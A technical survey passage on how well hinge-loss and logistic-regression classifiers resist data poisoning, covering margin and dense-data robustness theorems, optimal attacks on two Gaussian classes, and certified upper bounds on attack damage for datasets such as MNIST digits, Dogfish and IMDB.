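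Minimising the hinge loss once would still tolerate only about ε²/√*d* in this setting, because the attacker can put all the poison directly opposite *u*. The algorithm therefore works in rounds. It starts with a rough boundary, keeps only the examples in a band around it, and looks for a better boundary nearby using a hinge loss rescaled to the band's width. Outside the band, these nearby boundaries almost always agree with the true rule. Each round cuts the error by a constant factor and narrows the band. If the error halves each time, reaching 1% takes about seven rounds.

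Narrowing the band can raise the poisoning rate within it, because the attacker may have put all the poison there. If the band holds a share *b* of the clean data, that rate can reach about η/*b*. The last band holds a share of order ε, so η has to stay below some constant times ε.

Even inside the band, a false example can lie close to the boundary but be long enough to turn it. The algorithm therefore weights the examples so that their spread in directions near the current *w* is about as small as it would be for clean data. Poisoned examples that are very long, or that all point the same way, then lose most of their influence. Awasthi and colleagues add that a variant of Kearns and Li's argument applies even to inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, so for this kind of data no algorithm can improve on order ε by more than a constant factor.

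These distributions have no gap between the classes, and the boundary runs through the densest part of the data. Talwar (2020) notes in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* that they are incompatible with any reasonable margin. The two families of proofs therefore apply to different tasks. According to *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026), the best known tolerance from conditions on the distribution alone is of order ε, and adding a margin to such conditions raises it to a constant.

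### Narrow margins and real datasets

The next table compares the guarantees for efficient algorithms at ε = 5%, γ = 0.01 and *d* = 10,000. It ignores constants and, in the first row, logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between the rows are meaningful.

| Method | Assumption about the clean data | Order of tolerated η | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li's batches | None | ε/*d* | 0.0005% |
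| Servedio's capped boosting | Margin γ | εγ | 0.05% |
| Long and Servedio's random halfspaces | Margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) | 0.11% |
| Awasthi and colleagues' shrinking bands | Isotropic log-concave | ε | 5% |

The first row comes from the previous section's method of splitting the training set into batches. A halfspace takes about *d*/ε clean examples to learn, so the method gives a tolerance of order ε/*d* without any margin. Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, points out that a bound of εγ is therefore no better than this at γ = 1/*d*, or 0.0001 in this example. He says the interesting range starts at about γ = 1/√*d*, or 0.01, where the margin begins to reduce the number of clean examples a learner needs.

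With a margin of γ, the learner needs on the order of 1/(εγ²) examples, so the batch method would tolerate a poisoned fraction of about εγ². Capped boosting tolerates εγ, which is ten times as much at γ = 0.1. A wide margin thus protects a task because the learner needs fewer examples and each clean example moves it further toward the correct classifier.

The upper limits in this section come from constructed tasks rather than attacks on real datasets. Each task has two or three distinct clean inputs at the minimum distance from the boundary, and the attacker may insert points as far out as the scaling allows. In *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015), Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues observe that Ben-David and colleagues' examples depend on distant points with wrong labels. Filtering out distant points might stop such attacks, but it wouldn't make the hinge loss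 safe in general. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues also prove that minimising the hinge loss once can leave a lasting error even when the inputs are uniform over a ball and each label flips with a probability below one half, provided this probability varies from place to place.

Real classifiers often do much better than the guarantees. When Suya and colleagues poisoned the sixes and nines at a rate of 3%, a support vector machine lost 2.7 points of accuracy. At that rate, the hinge-loss guarantee allows an error of 100% for any margin below 0.031. Talwar likewise describes support vector machines as surprisingly robust in practice. This may be partly because most clean examples lie well beyond the margin, as in Task A, and so pull much harder than γ.

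## Proofs that combine a margin with dense data

The efficient algorithms in the previous section relied on either a margin or a well-behaved distribution, and the poisoning rate they tolerated shrank with the target error ε. Talwar considered clean data with both properties, where the classes lie apart and nearly every example has many others nearby. Ordinary hinge-loss training can then reach an error far below the poisoning rate, which no learner can do on the worst tasks.

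### The dense pancake condition

Suppose again that the true boundary passes through the origin. Multiplying each clean input by its label reflects the negative examples through the origin and puts all the clean data on the positive side. A clean point and a direction then define a slab perpendicular to that direction, extending a distance τ to either side of the point. Talwar calls this slab a pancake because it is thin in that direction and unlimited in every other. It is ρ-dense if it contains at least a share ρ of the clean data.

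The pancake of a point *z* with label *y* along a unit vector *w* consists of all examples (*x*, *y*′) with |*y*′(*w*·*x*) − *y*(*w*·*z*)| ≤ τ. The dense pancake condition requires that, for every *w*, all but a fraction β of the clean points have ρ-dense pancakes.

A point can meet this requirement without having any close neighbours. For example, Gaussian inputs in 10,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction each have a length of about 1. Two random inputs are about 1.4 apart, but along any fixed direction they typically differ by only about 0.014. With τ = 0.061, 99% of the points have pancakes that contain 99% of the data. If the data form *k* clusters of equal size, the guaranteed density drops by a factor of *k*, because a pancake may cover only one cluster. A small ρ is therefore a sign that some group in the data is small and isolated.

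The theorem also needs a measure of how hard the poisoned examples can pull together. For any subset of them, add up the vectors *yx* and take the length of the total. The largest length that any subset can produce is the sum norm, *S*. (Subsets matter because the hinge loss ignores examples with a score above 1, so not all of the poison need be active at once.)

Let the training set have *n* examples, let τ be at most γ/2, and let the learner minimise the hinge loss over weight vectors of length at most 1/γ. Talwar proved that if

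(1 − η)ργ*n* > 2*S*,

the resulting classifier errs on at most a share β of the clean data. The poisoning rate affects whether the condition holds, but it doesn't appear in the error.

### Why a misclassified point leads to a contradiction

At the minimum of the loss, the gradients from all the examples sum to zero. Suppose the trained weights *w* misclassify a clean point *z* whose pancake along *w* is dense. Then the score of *z* is at most zero. Its neighbours in the pancake lie at most γ/2 beyond the boundary, and *w* has length at most 1/γ, so none of their scores exceeds ½. The hinge loss gives every example with a score below 1 its full gradient, so all these neighbours contribute fully to the sum.

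Each of these neighbours pulls by at least γ in the direction *u* of the true rule, and there are at least (1 − η)ρ*n* of them. The other clean examples pull towards *u* or not at all, while the poisoned ones can pull back with a combined strength of at most *S*. If the neighbours' total pull exceeds *S*, the pulls don't cancel, so *w* cannot be the minimum. The minimum must therefore classify every point with a dense pancake correctly.

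The argument changes slightly once *w* reaches its maximum length, 1/γ, because a net pull along *w* may then remain. Talwar then considers only the part of *u* perpendicular to *w*. In that direction each neighbour still pulls by at least √(γ² − τ²), or 0.87γ when τ = γ/2. Any clean example that would pull the wrong way already has a score above 1, so it doesn't pull at all. The factor of 2 in the theorem more than makes up for the difference.

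Ben-David and colleagues bounded the number of mistakes by bounding the total loss. This proof allows the loss to stay large on many examples, because it uses only the balance of pulls. It also works when training stops close to a minimum, and for some non-convex losses.

Dense pancakes rule out the rare inputs on which the worst-case floor of η/(1 − η) depends, so the result is consistent with that floor. If the attacker can insert any input of length 1, the theorem requires ρ to exceed 2η/((1 − η)γ), which is 20% for η = 1% and γ = 0.1. Every pancake then holds about twenty times as many clean examples as there are poisoned ones in the whole training set. If a task does contain a rare, isolated group, its members fall in the share β, which the guarantee allows the learner to misclassify.

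### Inserted points and flipped labels

An attacker who inserts points can put them all in the same place, which gives a sum norm of η*n*. The condition becomes (1 − η)ργ > 2η, so the tolerated rate is of order ργ. This is consistent with Long and Servedio's limit of order εγ for convex losses, because the pancakes of the small group in their example have a density of only 2ε. When every pancake holds a fixed share of the data, the tolerated rate is of order γ.

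Combining a margin with dense data can give a much stronger guarantee than a margin alone. For γ = 0.1 and η = 1%, the guarantee of Ben-David and colleagues allows an error of 11%. If every pancake holds at least 21% of the clean data, Talwar's theorem guarantees no error.

The two small tasks from the first section show how the condition treats stray examples. In Task B, where the positive examples are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, a pancake at the edge of the class holds 12.5% of the data. With the boundary fixed at 0, the theorem guarantees tolerance to a poisoning rate of 1.2%, although an attacker would need 37.5%. In Task A, 98% of the data lie at distance 0.8 from the boundary and the strays at 0.01, so the margin of 0.01 limits the tolerance to 0.5%. Counting the strays as part of the poison and using a margin of 0.8 for the rest raises the tolerance to 28%, but the guarantee then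 no longer covers the 2% of strays. The rest of the data can therefore stay protected even when a few strays make the raw margin small.

An attacker who can only flip labels must use inputs already in the data. If these come from a log-concave distribution with a spread of 1/√*d* in every direction, each has a length of about 1, but they point mostly in different directions. Talwar uses a theorem about random matrices to show that it is unlikely that any *m* of the *n* examples have a sum norm above the order of √*m* + *m*·log(2*n*/*m*)/√*d*.

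With a million examples in 10,000 dimensions, 100,000 flipped labels can have a combined pull of about 3,300, up to a constant, while 100,000 inserted points can have a combined pull of 100,000. If the margin is 0.1 and every pancake holds half the clean data, the clean pull is 45,000. This is more than enough to outweigh the flipped labels, unless the constant is large, but far too little to outweigh the inserted points.

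A constant share of flipped labels is therefore harmless once the margin is a large enough multiple of 1/√*d*. The multiple matters because random Gaussian points already lie about 1/√*d* from any boundary through their centre, a margin Talwar calls trivial. Since 1/√*d* is also the spread of the data, the theorem requires a margin that is wide compared with the spread. This condition is close to separability, except that the margin is measured from the nearest example instead of the class average.

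The cluster centres must also lie within a distance of order γ from the origin. If a centre lies at a larger distance μ, the inputs in that cluster share a component of length μ, and an attacker who flips their labels can make them all push the classifier in the same direction. The tolerated rate then falls in proportion to γ/μ. The guarantee also needs on the order of *d* examples, up to logarithmic factors. Projecting the data onto random directions first replaces *d* with 1/γ², but Talwar left open whether the result holds for kernel methods without this step.

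### Limiting the variance before training

Inserted points do damage by lining up in the same direction, and Shen found a way to detect this. Suppose 1% of the training set is poison, placed at distance 1 along a direction in which the clean data have a standard deviation of 0.01. The clean data contribute about 0.0001 to the average squared coordinate in that direction, and the poison contributes 0.01, a hundred times as much.

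Shen's algorithm first discards inputs that are much too long. It then gives each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1, such that the weighted average of (*w*·*x*)² stays below a fixed limit in every direction *w*. The limit is about twice what the clean data would produce. The total weight must also stay high, so that the algorithm can't satisfy the limit by discarding most of the data. These constraints are linear in the weights, and the algorithm can find weights that satisfy them in polynomial time. Finally, it minimises the weighted hinge loss once. Awasthi, Balcan and Long used the same kind of weighting inside each of their shrinking bands, but here the margin makes a single round sufficient.

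The weights needn't identify the poison. If an attacker inserts examples that look exactly like clean ones, they will keep their full weight, but their combined influence will be no stronger than that of clean inputs.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the combined pull of *m* weighted poisoned points in any direction is at most √*m* times the square root of the sum of their weighted squared projections onto that direction. The limit on the variance keeps this sum at or below the order of *n*/*d*, and *m* is about η*n*, so the pull is at most of order √η·*n*/√*d*. Without weights it could be η*n*. The clean examples in a pancake pull with strength about ργ*n*. When γ is of order 1/√*d*, the dimension cancels, and the clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones as long as η stays below a constant times ρ².

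Shen's theorem covers equal mixtures of up to 64 log-concave clusters, with centres within 2γ of the origin and a margin of at least 16·log(2/ε)/√*d*. Under these conditions, the algorithm reaches any target error ε if the malicious noise rate η is at most 1/2³². This limit is tiny, but it was the first for an efficient algorithm not to shrink with ε, γ or 1/*d*.

Log-concave clusters need not have a margin, since a Gaussian has tails that cross every boundary. Shen therefore requires a margin only on the finite sample, and a second theorem replaces this requirement with a condition on the cluster centres. Each centre must lie at least 64·log²(*d*/(εδ))/√*d* from the boundary, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. A clean sample then has a wide margin with high probability, because it is unlikely that any of its points lies that far from its centre.

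### Sparse rules and several classes

In *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Zeng and Shen (2026) adapted the method to rules that use only *s* of the *d* coordinates. For example, a spam filter might track 10,000 words, of which only twenty matter. The algorithm also limits the sum of the absolute weights to √*s*, and it needs dense pancakes only along directions that satisfy this limit. The number of examples then grows as *s*² instead of *d*, apart from logarithmic factors. Even without poison, any learner needs on the order of *s*·(log(1/ε) + log(*d*/*s*)) examples under these assumptions, so a margin and dense clusters make a task much more robust but don't greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it.

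Finding the direction with the largest variance becomes NP-hard when the directions must be sparse, so Zeng and Shen solve a relaxed version. Their algorithm tolerates a poisoning rate of 1/2²⁸.

*Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* handles *k* classes and nasty noise. Earlier proofs relied on the surviving clean examples being a random sample, which fails when the attacker chooses which examples to replace. The algorithm splits the inputs into compact clusters without using the labels, deletes every example whose label differs from its cluster's majority, and then minimises an ordinary multiclass hinge loss. The deletion step resembles the majority vote that defeated the attacker in the earlier example of ten equal clusters. Both need each cluster to hold enough data that the poisoned examples can't outnumber the clean ones, which here means at least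 about 0.6/*k* of the data.

The tolerated rate is 1/(2¹²*k*²), or about 0.006% for two classes. The clusters need not be log-concave, but if they aren't, the margin has to grow as √(*k*/ε) instead of log(*k*/ε), because more of the data may lie far from the cluster centres.

### What the variance can't reveal

Shen's weights leave the attacker an influence proportional to √η, while flipped labels have an influence roughly proportional to η. At η = 0.01%, √η is 1%, a hundred times larger. Li traces the difference to the use of the variance. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and the attacker places this fraction of the training set 100 standard deviations out. These points add 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to the variance, as much as the clean data contribute. A limit of twice the clean variance therefore lets them all through, and their pull, averaged over the training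 set, is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, which is √η.

A stricter limit would catch this attack, so Li hides the poison among clean points. The clean data include two small clusters at 1/√η standard deviations on either side, with a combined share of 2η, and the attacker draws a further share η from the same clusters. A weighting that ignores the labels can't distinguish the poisoned points from the clean ones there. On average, a third of the weight it leaves in the clusters falls on poisoned points, and their influence remains of order √η.

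This example doesn't prove that a constant near 1/2³² is the best possible under Shen's assumptions, because at such low rates the two small clusters would hold far less than the 1/64 of the data that the theorem requires in every cluster. It also doesn't cover methods that use labels when removing outliers, as the multiclass algorithm does.

Higher moments make the distant points easier to detect. In the first example, these points add 0.0001 × 100⁴ = 10,000 to the average fourth power, which is 3 for a clean Gaussian. If the weights limit the average of (*w*·*x*)^(2*t*), the influence falls to order η^(1 − 1/(2*t*)). For η = 0.01%, this is 1% with the variance (*t* = 1) and 0.1% with the fourth moment (*t* = 2), ignoring a factor that grows with *t*. However, the running time grows as *n* to a power proportional to *t*, and the tolerated rate never exceeds ρ/4.

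Li also explains the factor log(1/ε) in the margin. In a log-concave cluster, a share ε of the points may lie more than about log(1/ε) standard deviations from the centre. A pancake around such a point must be wide enough to reach the bulk of the data, and the margin must be at least twice τ. A lower target error therefore requires better-separated data. With a margin of 85 standard deviations, Shen's formula allows a target error of 1%. With a margin of 50, it guarantees no error below 8.8%, however many examples the learner collects.

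Shen had hoped to remove the factor by repeating the procedure in shrinking bands. According to Li, the factor has to stay as long as the proof is a single step that uses only a fixed number of the clean data's moments. For any *t*, some distribution on *t* + 1 points has the same first 2*t* moments as the clean data but leaves every band sufficiently far from the centre empty, so the moments alone aren't enough to show that a pancake that far out is dense. One can keep the margin fixed and use more moments instead, but their number must grow with log(1/ε), and the exponent of the running time grows with it.

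These are limits on a method of proof. Shen's algorithm never checks the pancakes, so it may do better on a given dataset than anyone can prove from moments. Li leaves open whether shrinking bands would avoid the problem.

### How realistic the conditions are

The next table gives the proven rates and the margins, in standard deviations within a cluster, that the theorems require for a target error of 1%.

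| Guarantee | Attacker | Margin | Tolerated η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Malicious noise | 85 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| Zeng and Shen, sparse rules | Malicious noise | 45 | 1 in 270 million |
| *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, two classes | Nasty noise | At least 50 | 1 in 16,000 |

The first guarantee covers poisoning rates only up to one in 4.3 billion, so it wouldn't cover a single poisoned image in a dataset of 400 million. It also requires more than 100 trillion examples when *d* = 10,000 and δ = 5%. Li found that one step in the proof assumes a poisoning rate of at least one in eight, and fixed this by setting a different minimum sample size.

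Such numbers are a poor guide to the poisoning rate at which learning fails. Shen made little effort to optimise them, and the last inequality in the proof allows 1/2²⁸, or 1/2¹⁸ for two clusters. Zeng and Shen expect more careful work to give 2⁻⁹/*k*² for *k* clusters, which is about 0.05% for two. Even that is probably far from the true limit. A learner that knew 64 equal clusters in advance could take a majority vote in each and withstand a poisoning rate of about 1.5%, tens of millions of times the proven rate.

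The required margins are harder to justify, because one of the easiest real tasks in the literature falls far short of them. On the sixes and nines that Suya and colleagues poisoned, a support vector machine had a clean error of 0.3%. If the two classes were Gaussian, that error would put the boundary about 2.75 standard deviations from each class average. Shen's theorem requires even the nearest clean example to be 85 standard deviations from the boundary, and the version without a margin puts the cluster centres at about 18,000 for the same *d*, ε and δ. Talwar's conditions are milder, but a Gaussian cluster still needs a margin of about 12 standard deviations for an error of 1%.

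The assumption about spread is also doubtful for many kinds of data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, so a few directions account for much of the variation. Flipped examples can line up along those directions, which weakens the argument that their pulls mostly cancel.

So the proofs offer no usable guarantee for a dataset like the sixes and nines. They do give good reason to think that a margin that is wide compared with the spread and the absence of small, isolated groups together protect a task from indiscriminate attacks. Neither property is enough alone, since the wedge in Li's earlier example lay far from the boundary and was still vulnerable.

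Talwar's basic theorem may be more useful in practice than the results built on it, because it assumes no particular distribution. The proof needs dense pancakes only along the direction that training finds, and one can estimate the density there from a modest set of trusted examples. Talwar suggests such a check but reports no measurements on real data. The test would be demanding, since against inserted points at η = 3%, a task with a margin of 0.1 would need pancakes that hold 62% of the clean data, and with a margin below 0.062 no density would be high enough.

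## The strongest possible attack: an exact solution for two Gaussian classes, and bounds for real datasets

The proofs so far guarantee safety only at tiny poisoning rates or for very wide margins. Experiments cannot settle whether a dataset is safe, because when every known attack fails, the dataset may be robust or nobody may have found the right attack yet. Settling this requires knowing how much damage the best possible attack would do. Suya and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simple model, and several papers give bounds for real datasets. In this section, η is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, except where the attack flips labels.

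### What makes an attack optimal

In Suya and colleagues' definition, the attacker sees a clean sample and may add examples from the constraint set, up to η times the size of that sample. The victim then trains a model by minimising the loss on the clean and added examples together. The optimal attack is the set of added examples that maximises the model's error on fresh clean data.

This is hard to analyse for a particular sample, so a second definition replaces the sample with the distribution it came from, and the added examples with a distribution of poison. The errors under the two definitions converge as the sample grows, provided the loss has a single, well-defined minimum and the error changes gradually with the classifier's parameters. Regularised linear classifiers usually meet these conditions.

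An optimal attacker can use the whole budget whenever the constraint set includes the clean data. If the best attack needs only part of the budget, the attacker can fill the rest with examples drawn from the mixture of clean and poisoned data already in the training set, which doesn't move the minimum of the training loss. An attack that does less damage at a higher η is therefore not optimal, and this happens with several leading attacks on Enron, a dataset of spam and legitimate emails.

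### Two Gaussian classes on a line

In the model that Suya and colleagues solved, each input is a single number. Half the clean examples are negative, drawn from a Gaussian with mean −*m*, and half are positive, drawn from a Gaussian with mean *m*. Both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1. (The theorem also covers other pairs of means and other standard deviations, as long as both classes have the same standard deviation.) The attacker can insert any number between −*u* and *u*, with either label.

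The victim chooses a direction *w*, which must be either 1 or −1, and an offset *b* to minimise the hinge loss for the score *wx* + *b*. With *w* = 1 the classifier correctly labels large numbers positive, and with *w* = −1 it wrongly labels them negative.

Fixing the size of *w* greatly simplifies the attacker's problem. Every example with a positive hinge loss pulls on the offset with the same strength, however far away it is, so a poisoned example at 60 moves the boundary no further than one at 5. But the example at 60 has a much larger loss, which can make the training loss higher for the correct direction than for the reversed one.

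The attacker therefore needs only two kinds of poison, positive examples at −*u* and negative examples at *u*. Any other attack can be converted to this form. For the classifier it produces with *w* = 1, some poisoned examples push the offset up and others push it down. The attacker can move the first group to −*u* with positive labels and the second to *u* with negative labels, and split any examples that exert no pull evenly between the two ends. The offset stays the same, and the loss of the correct direction cannot fall. The reversed classifier has no loss on the moved points, provided that *u* is at least 1 and the midpoint between the classes lies at least 1 inside the permitted range.

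Theorem 5.3 then gives two possible outcomes. Write Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below *z*, so that the clean error is Φ(−*m*). If the poison can make the total loss of the correct direction at least as large as that of the reversed one, the direction flips and the error becomes Φ(*m*), which is 1 minus the clean error. Otherwise the boundary only shifts by some distance *s*, and the error is

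½Φ(−*m* + *s*) + ½Φ(−*m* − *s*).

To flip the direction, the attacker puts half the poison at each end. To shift the boundary, they put it all at one end.

With η = 3% and *u* = 60, each poisoned example has a loss of 61 under the correct direction, so together the poisoned examples add 0.03 × 61 = 1.83 to the average clean loss. The next table compares the two directions.

| Class means | Loss with correct direction | Loss with reversed direction | Outcome | Error |
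|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.40 + 1.83 = 2.23 | 2.01 | Direction flips | 15.9% → 84.1% |
| ±2 | 0.08 + 1.83 = 1.91 | 3.00 | Boundary shifts | 2.28% → 2.36% |

Moving each class mean one standard deviation further out turns a catastrophic attack into a negligible one. When the classes are further apart, reversing the classifier's direction would misclassify the clean examples by a wider distance, so the attacker needs more extreme poison to cause the reversal. At η = 3%, this takes a *u* of about 53 for means of ±1, 96 for ±2 and 132 for ±3.

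These are very distant points. If the victim discarded everything beyond ±5, flipping the direction would take a ratio of 27% for means of ±1 and 49% for ±2. But once the direction flips, well-separated classes have a higher error than classes that overlap more. With *u* = 100, the error for means of ±2 rises from 2.3% to 97.7%.

### When the boundary only shifts

The shift *s* is the distance at which the clean examples' pull on the boundary balances the poison's:

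½Φ(*s* − *m* + 1) − ½Φ(−*s* − *m* + 1) = η.

Solving this for η = 3%, with *u* too small to flip the direction, gives the following results.

| Class means | Clean error | Shift of the boundary | Error after the attack | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 15.87% | 0.08 | 15.93% | 0.07 |
| ±2 | 2.28% | 0.12 | 2.36% | 0.08 |
| ±3 | 0.13% | 0.50 | 0.32% | 0.18 |
| ±4 | 0.003% | 1.45 | 0.27% | 0.26 |

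In this example, the boundary moves further and the error rises by more as the classes move apart. Suya and colleagues write the opposite, that when the direction can't flip, a larger ratio of separation to spread makes it harder to move the boundary in a way that raises the error. Their summary does hold for the final error, which falls in every row.

This is because a clean example affects the boundary only if it lies within a distance of 1 of it or on the wrong side. When the classes are far apart, hardly any examples do, so the poison can push the boundary across the gap toward one class until 6% of that class lies within 1 of the boundary or on the wrong side. About 0.53% of the class is then on the wrong side, which is 0.27% of all the clean data. The rise in error therefore approaches 0.27 percentage points but never exceeds it, however far apart the classes are.

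In their simulations, Suya and colleagues fixed the class means at −10 and 0 and varied the spread. The error after the attack fell as the ratio of separation to spread increased. According to the theorem's formula, however, the error added by the attack first grows and then shrinks. It is 0.13 points at a ratio of 2, 0.66 at 6 and 0.27 at 10. The added error therefore depends on both the ratio and the size of the spread relative to the width of the hinge loss, which is 1 here because *w* is fixed.

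All of these rises are far below η, so the attacks are ineffective by the usual standard. The model supports the idea that separated classes are robust as long as the direction can't flip, but not the stronger claim that more separation always means less damage.

### Letting the weight vary

A real support vector machine can set *w* to any value, so it can reduce the poison's loss by making *w* smaller when the poison is far away.

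The balance of pulls described in the section on margins then determines whether the direction flips. If half the poison is at each end, the direction flips when the poison's pull, η*u*, exceeds the clean data's pull, *m*. For η = 3% and means of ±1, ±2 and ±3, this takes a *u* of 33, 67 and 100, compared with 53, 96 and 132 when the weight is fixed. With means of ±2 and *u* = 80, the theorem gives a worst error of 2.4%, but a learner free to choose *w* can have an error of 97.7%.

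The attacker also gains when the direction stays the same. Suppose the means are ±2 and all the poison is at 60. A learner without a penalty on large weights would choose *w* = 2.3 on the clean data, but the poison reduces this to 0.27. More clean examples then have a positive loss, including many far from the boundary, and the boundary shifts by 0.32, compared with 0.12 when the weight is fixed. The error rises to 2.8%, an increase about seven times as large.

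Suya and colleagues observed the same pattern in simulations with a free weight, where the damage grew gradually with *u*, and faster when the classes were less separated. They left the theory of this case to future work. For distant poison, Theorem 5.3 therefore exactly solves a problem that is easier for the victim than the real one.

### A bound that holds against every attacker

Real datasets have many dimensions and no convenient formula, so we can only bound the strongest attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute such a bound for a given dataset. In the paper, the victim first removes examples outside a constraint set and then minimises a convex loss on the rest.

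The argument has four steps.

1. With enough data and some regularisation, the loss on clean test data is close to the loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the poison's loss can only increase the total.
3. The victim's model minimises this total, so any other model θ has a total at least as high.
4. For a fixed θ, the worst possible poison consists of copies of the one admissible example on which θ has the largest loss.

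The loss after any attack is therefore at most about

*U*(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + η × (largest loss of θ on an admissible example).

The hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so *U*(θ) also bounds the error rate. Any θ gives a valid bound, and the aim is to find the lowest. A good θ fits the clean data fairly well but has no very large loss anywhere in the constraint set.

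Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly finds the admissible example with the largest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example and the clean data. The examples it finds form an attack. For a fixed constraint set and a convex loss, the total training loss that this attack causes approaches the bound as the number of poisoned examples grows, so neither the attack nor the bound can be improved much by that measure. The gap between the attack's test error and the bound may still be large, because the total training loss includes the loss on the poisoned examples.

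They tested two filters based on the class averages. The "sphere" removes examples too far from the average of their labelled class. The "slab" does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two averages. In the first experiments, the victim used both filters and knew the true averages, which no real victim would know.

For handwritten ones and sevens, the upper bound on the error was 7%, even when the attacker added 30% poison. For Dogfish, the set of dog and fish photographs, it was 10%. None of the attacks tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset.

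A bound below η is possible only because the filter restricts which inputs can carry which label. If the attacker could give some admissible input either label, any model would have a loss of at least 1 on one of the two versions, and *U*(θ) could not fall below η. On these image datasets, an example labelled "seven" has to look enough like a seven to pass the filter. The classes are so far apart that a model can easily fit any example that passes without losing much accuracy on the clean data.

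Film reviews from IMDB were much more vulnerable. With 3% poison, the attack raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter again knew the true averages. The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative by which of 89,527 words they contained. Most of those words do little to separate the two classes, but they enlarge the constraint set. Steinhardt and colleagues think this gives the attacker room to build harmful examples that pass the filter.

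When the filter had to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error from about 1% on each dataset to 40% on ones and sevens and 22% on Dogfish. The attacker could shift an estimated average, which rotated the slab and let in points that a filter using the true averages would have rejected. At 5% poison or less, the bounds still showed that both datasets were safe. A wide separation between the classes is therefore a weaker defence when the victim has to estimate the classes' locations from poisoned data.

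These bounds rely on the approximations that the training and test losses are close and that the filter does not remove clean examples the model needs. Computing a bound also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the bounds to assess a defence in advance rather than to guarantee that a deployed model is safe.

### Separability and the size of the constraint set

Suya and colleagues used the same argument to connect the bound to properties of the task. In their Theorem 5.7, θ is the model trained on clean data, with weights *w*. The projected constraint size is the width of the constraint set along those weights, meaning the difference between the largest and smallest values of *w*·*x* that the attacker can insert. For the hinge loss, the theorem gives

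error after the best attack ≤ clean loss + η × (1 + projected constraint size).

The bound assumes that the classifier's boundary runs through the constraint set, as it normally does. The first term is small when the classes are far apart relative to their spread, because most clean examples then have no loss. The second is small when the attacker can't insert points far out along the direction the classifier uses. The constraint set can be huge in other directions without affecting the bound.

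The two Gaussian classes show how loose the theorem can be. Let the means be ±2, η = 3% and *u* = 6, so the poison must stay roughly within the range of the clean data. The victim can choose any weight, with no penalty on large ones.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Bound from Theorem 5.7 | 93% |
| Same bound, using the clean model's actual largest loss | 51% |
| *U*(θ) with the best choice of θ | 28% |
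| Error with all the poison at 6 | 2.3% |

Theorem 5.7 uses the full width of the constraint set, but in this example an inserted point can be at most half that distance from the boundary. Using half the width lowers the bound from 93% to 51%. The clean model is also a poor choice of θ. Its weight of 2.3 works well on the clean data but gives a wrongly labelled point at 6 a loss of 15. Reducing the weight to 0.76 raises the clean loss from 0.06 to 0.11 but cuts the poison's contribution from 0.45 to 0.17.

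Even the best θ gives a bound of 28%, of which 17 percentage points come from the loss on the poison. The bound includes this loss as if it were error on clean data, although a victim may misclassify the poison and still classify clean data correctly. The remaining 11 points come from clean examples, many of which θ classifies correctly but with a positive hinge loss.

The gap is also wide on real data. Suya and colleagues found the following limits on the error of a support vector machine trained with 3% poison and no filter.

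| Dataset | Clean error | Best known attack | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens | 1.2% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 8.7% | 34.9% |

The worst possible error lies somewhere between the last two columns, assuming that training and test losses are close. Both datasets would count as vulnerable if judged by the upper bounds alone. Suya and colleagues suspect that the worst possible error is closer to what the attacks achieved, because the bound replaces mistakes with the hinge loss and then lets the attacker maximise that loss. This seems plausible, and the Gaussian example behaves the same way, but it doesn't prove that the ones and sevens are robust.

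The theorem is more useful for explaining what to measure, since its formula can't predict how large the damage will be. Across benchmark datasets, the damage from known attacks tracks both the separation between classes relative to their spread and the separation relative to the constraint set.

### Models that a small amount of poison cannot produce

The limits of an attack also depend on which model the attacker wants the victim to end up with. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison it takes to produce a given set of weights. For training to stop at those weights, the attacker has to find poisoned examples whose gradients there cancel those of the clean examples.

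Suppose an attacker wants logistic regression, a linear classifier that minimises the logistic loss, to learn target weights *w* that misclassify most of the clean data. The clean data pull *w* towards zero, because smaller weights would reduce the loss on the misclassified examples. To counter this pull, the attacker has to insert examples that *w* classifies correctly and whose loss would fall if *w* were larger. Each poisoned example can counter only a limited amount of the pull.

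An inserted example with score *t* on its correct side resists the shrinking with strength *t*/(1 + e^*t*). This is small when *t* is near zero, and small again when *t* is large, because the example then has almost no loss left to reduce. The maximum is about 0.28, at a score of about 1.28. Distance therefore doesn't give the attacker unlimited power here, and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples must be at least

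τ = (clean data's pull on *w* towards zero) / 0.28,

where the pull is the inner product of *w* with the average gradient of the clean loss. Below τ, no poison can produce *w*, whatever the constraint set. Above it, suitable poison exists if the attacker can insert any input. Squared-error regression has no such threshold, because a single example's pull can be as strong as the attacker likes in either direction. Any amount of poison can then produce any target.

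Lu and colleagues confirmed the threshold on a small dataset of four clusters, which logistic regression can classify perfectly. They chose target weights that misclassify every example. Their attack, which adjusts the inserted inputs until the gradients cancel, reduced accuracy to zero only once η reached τ.

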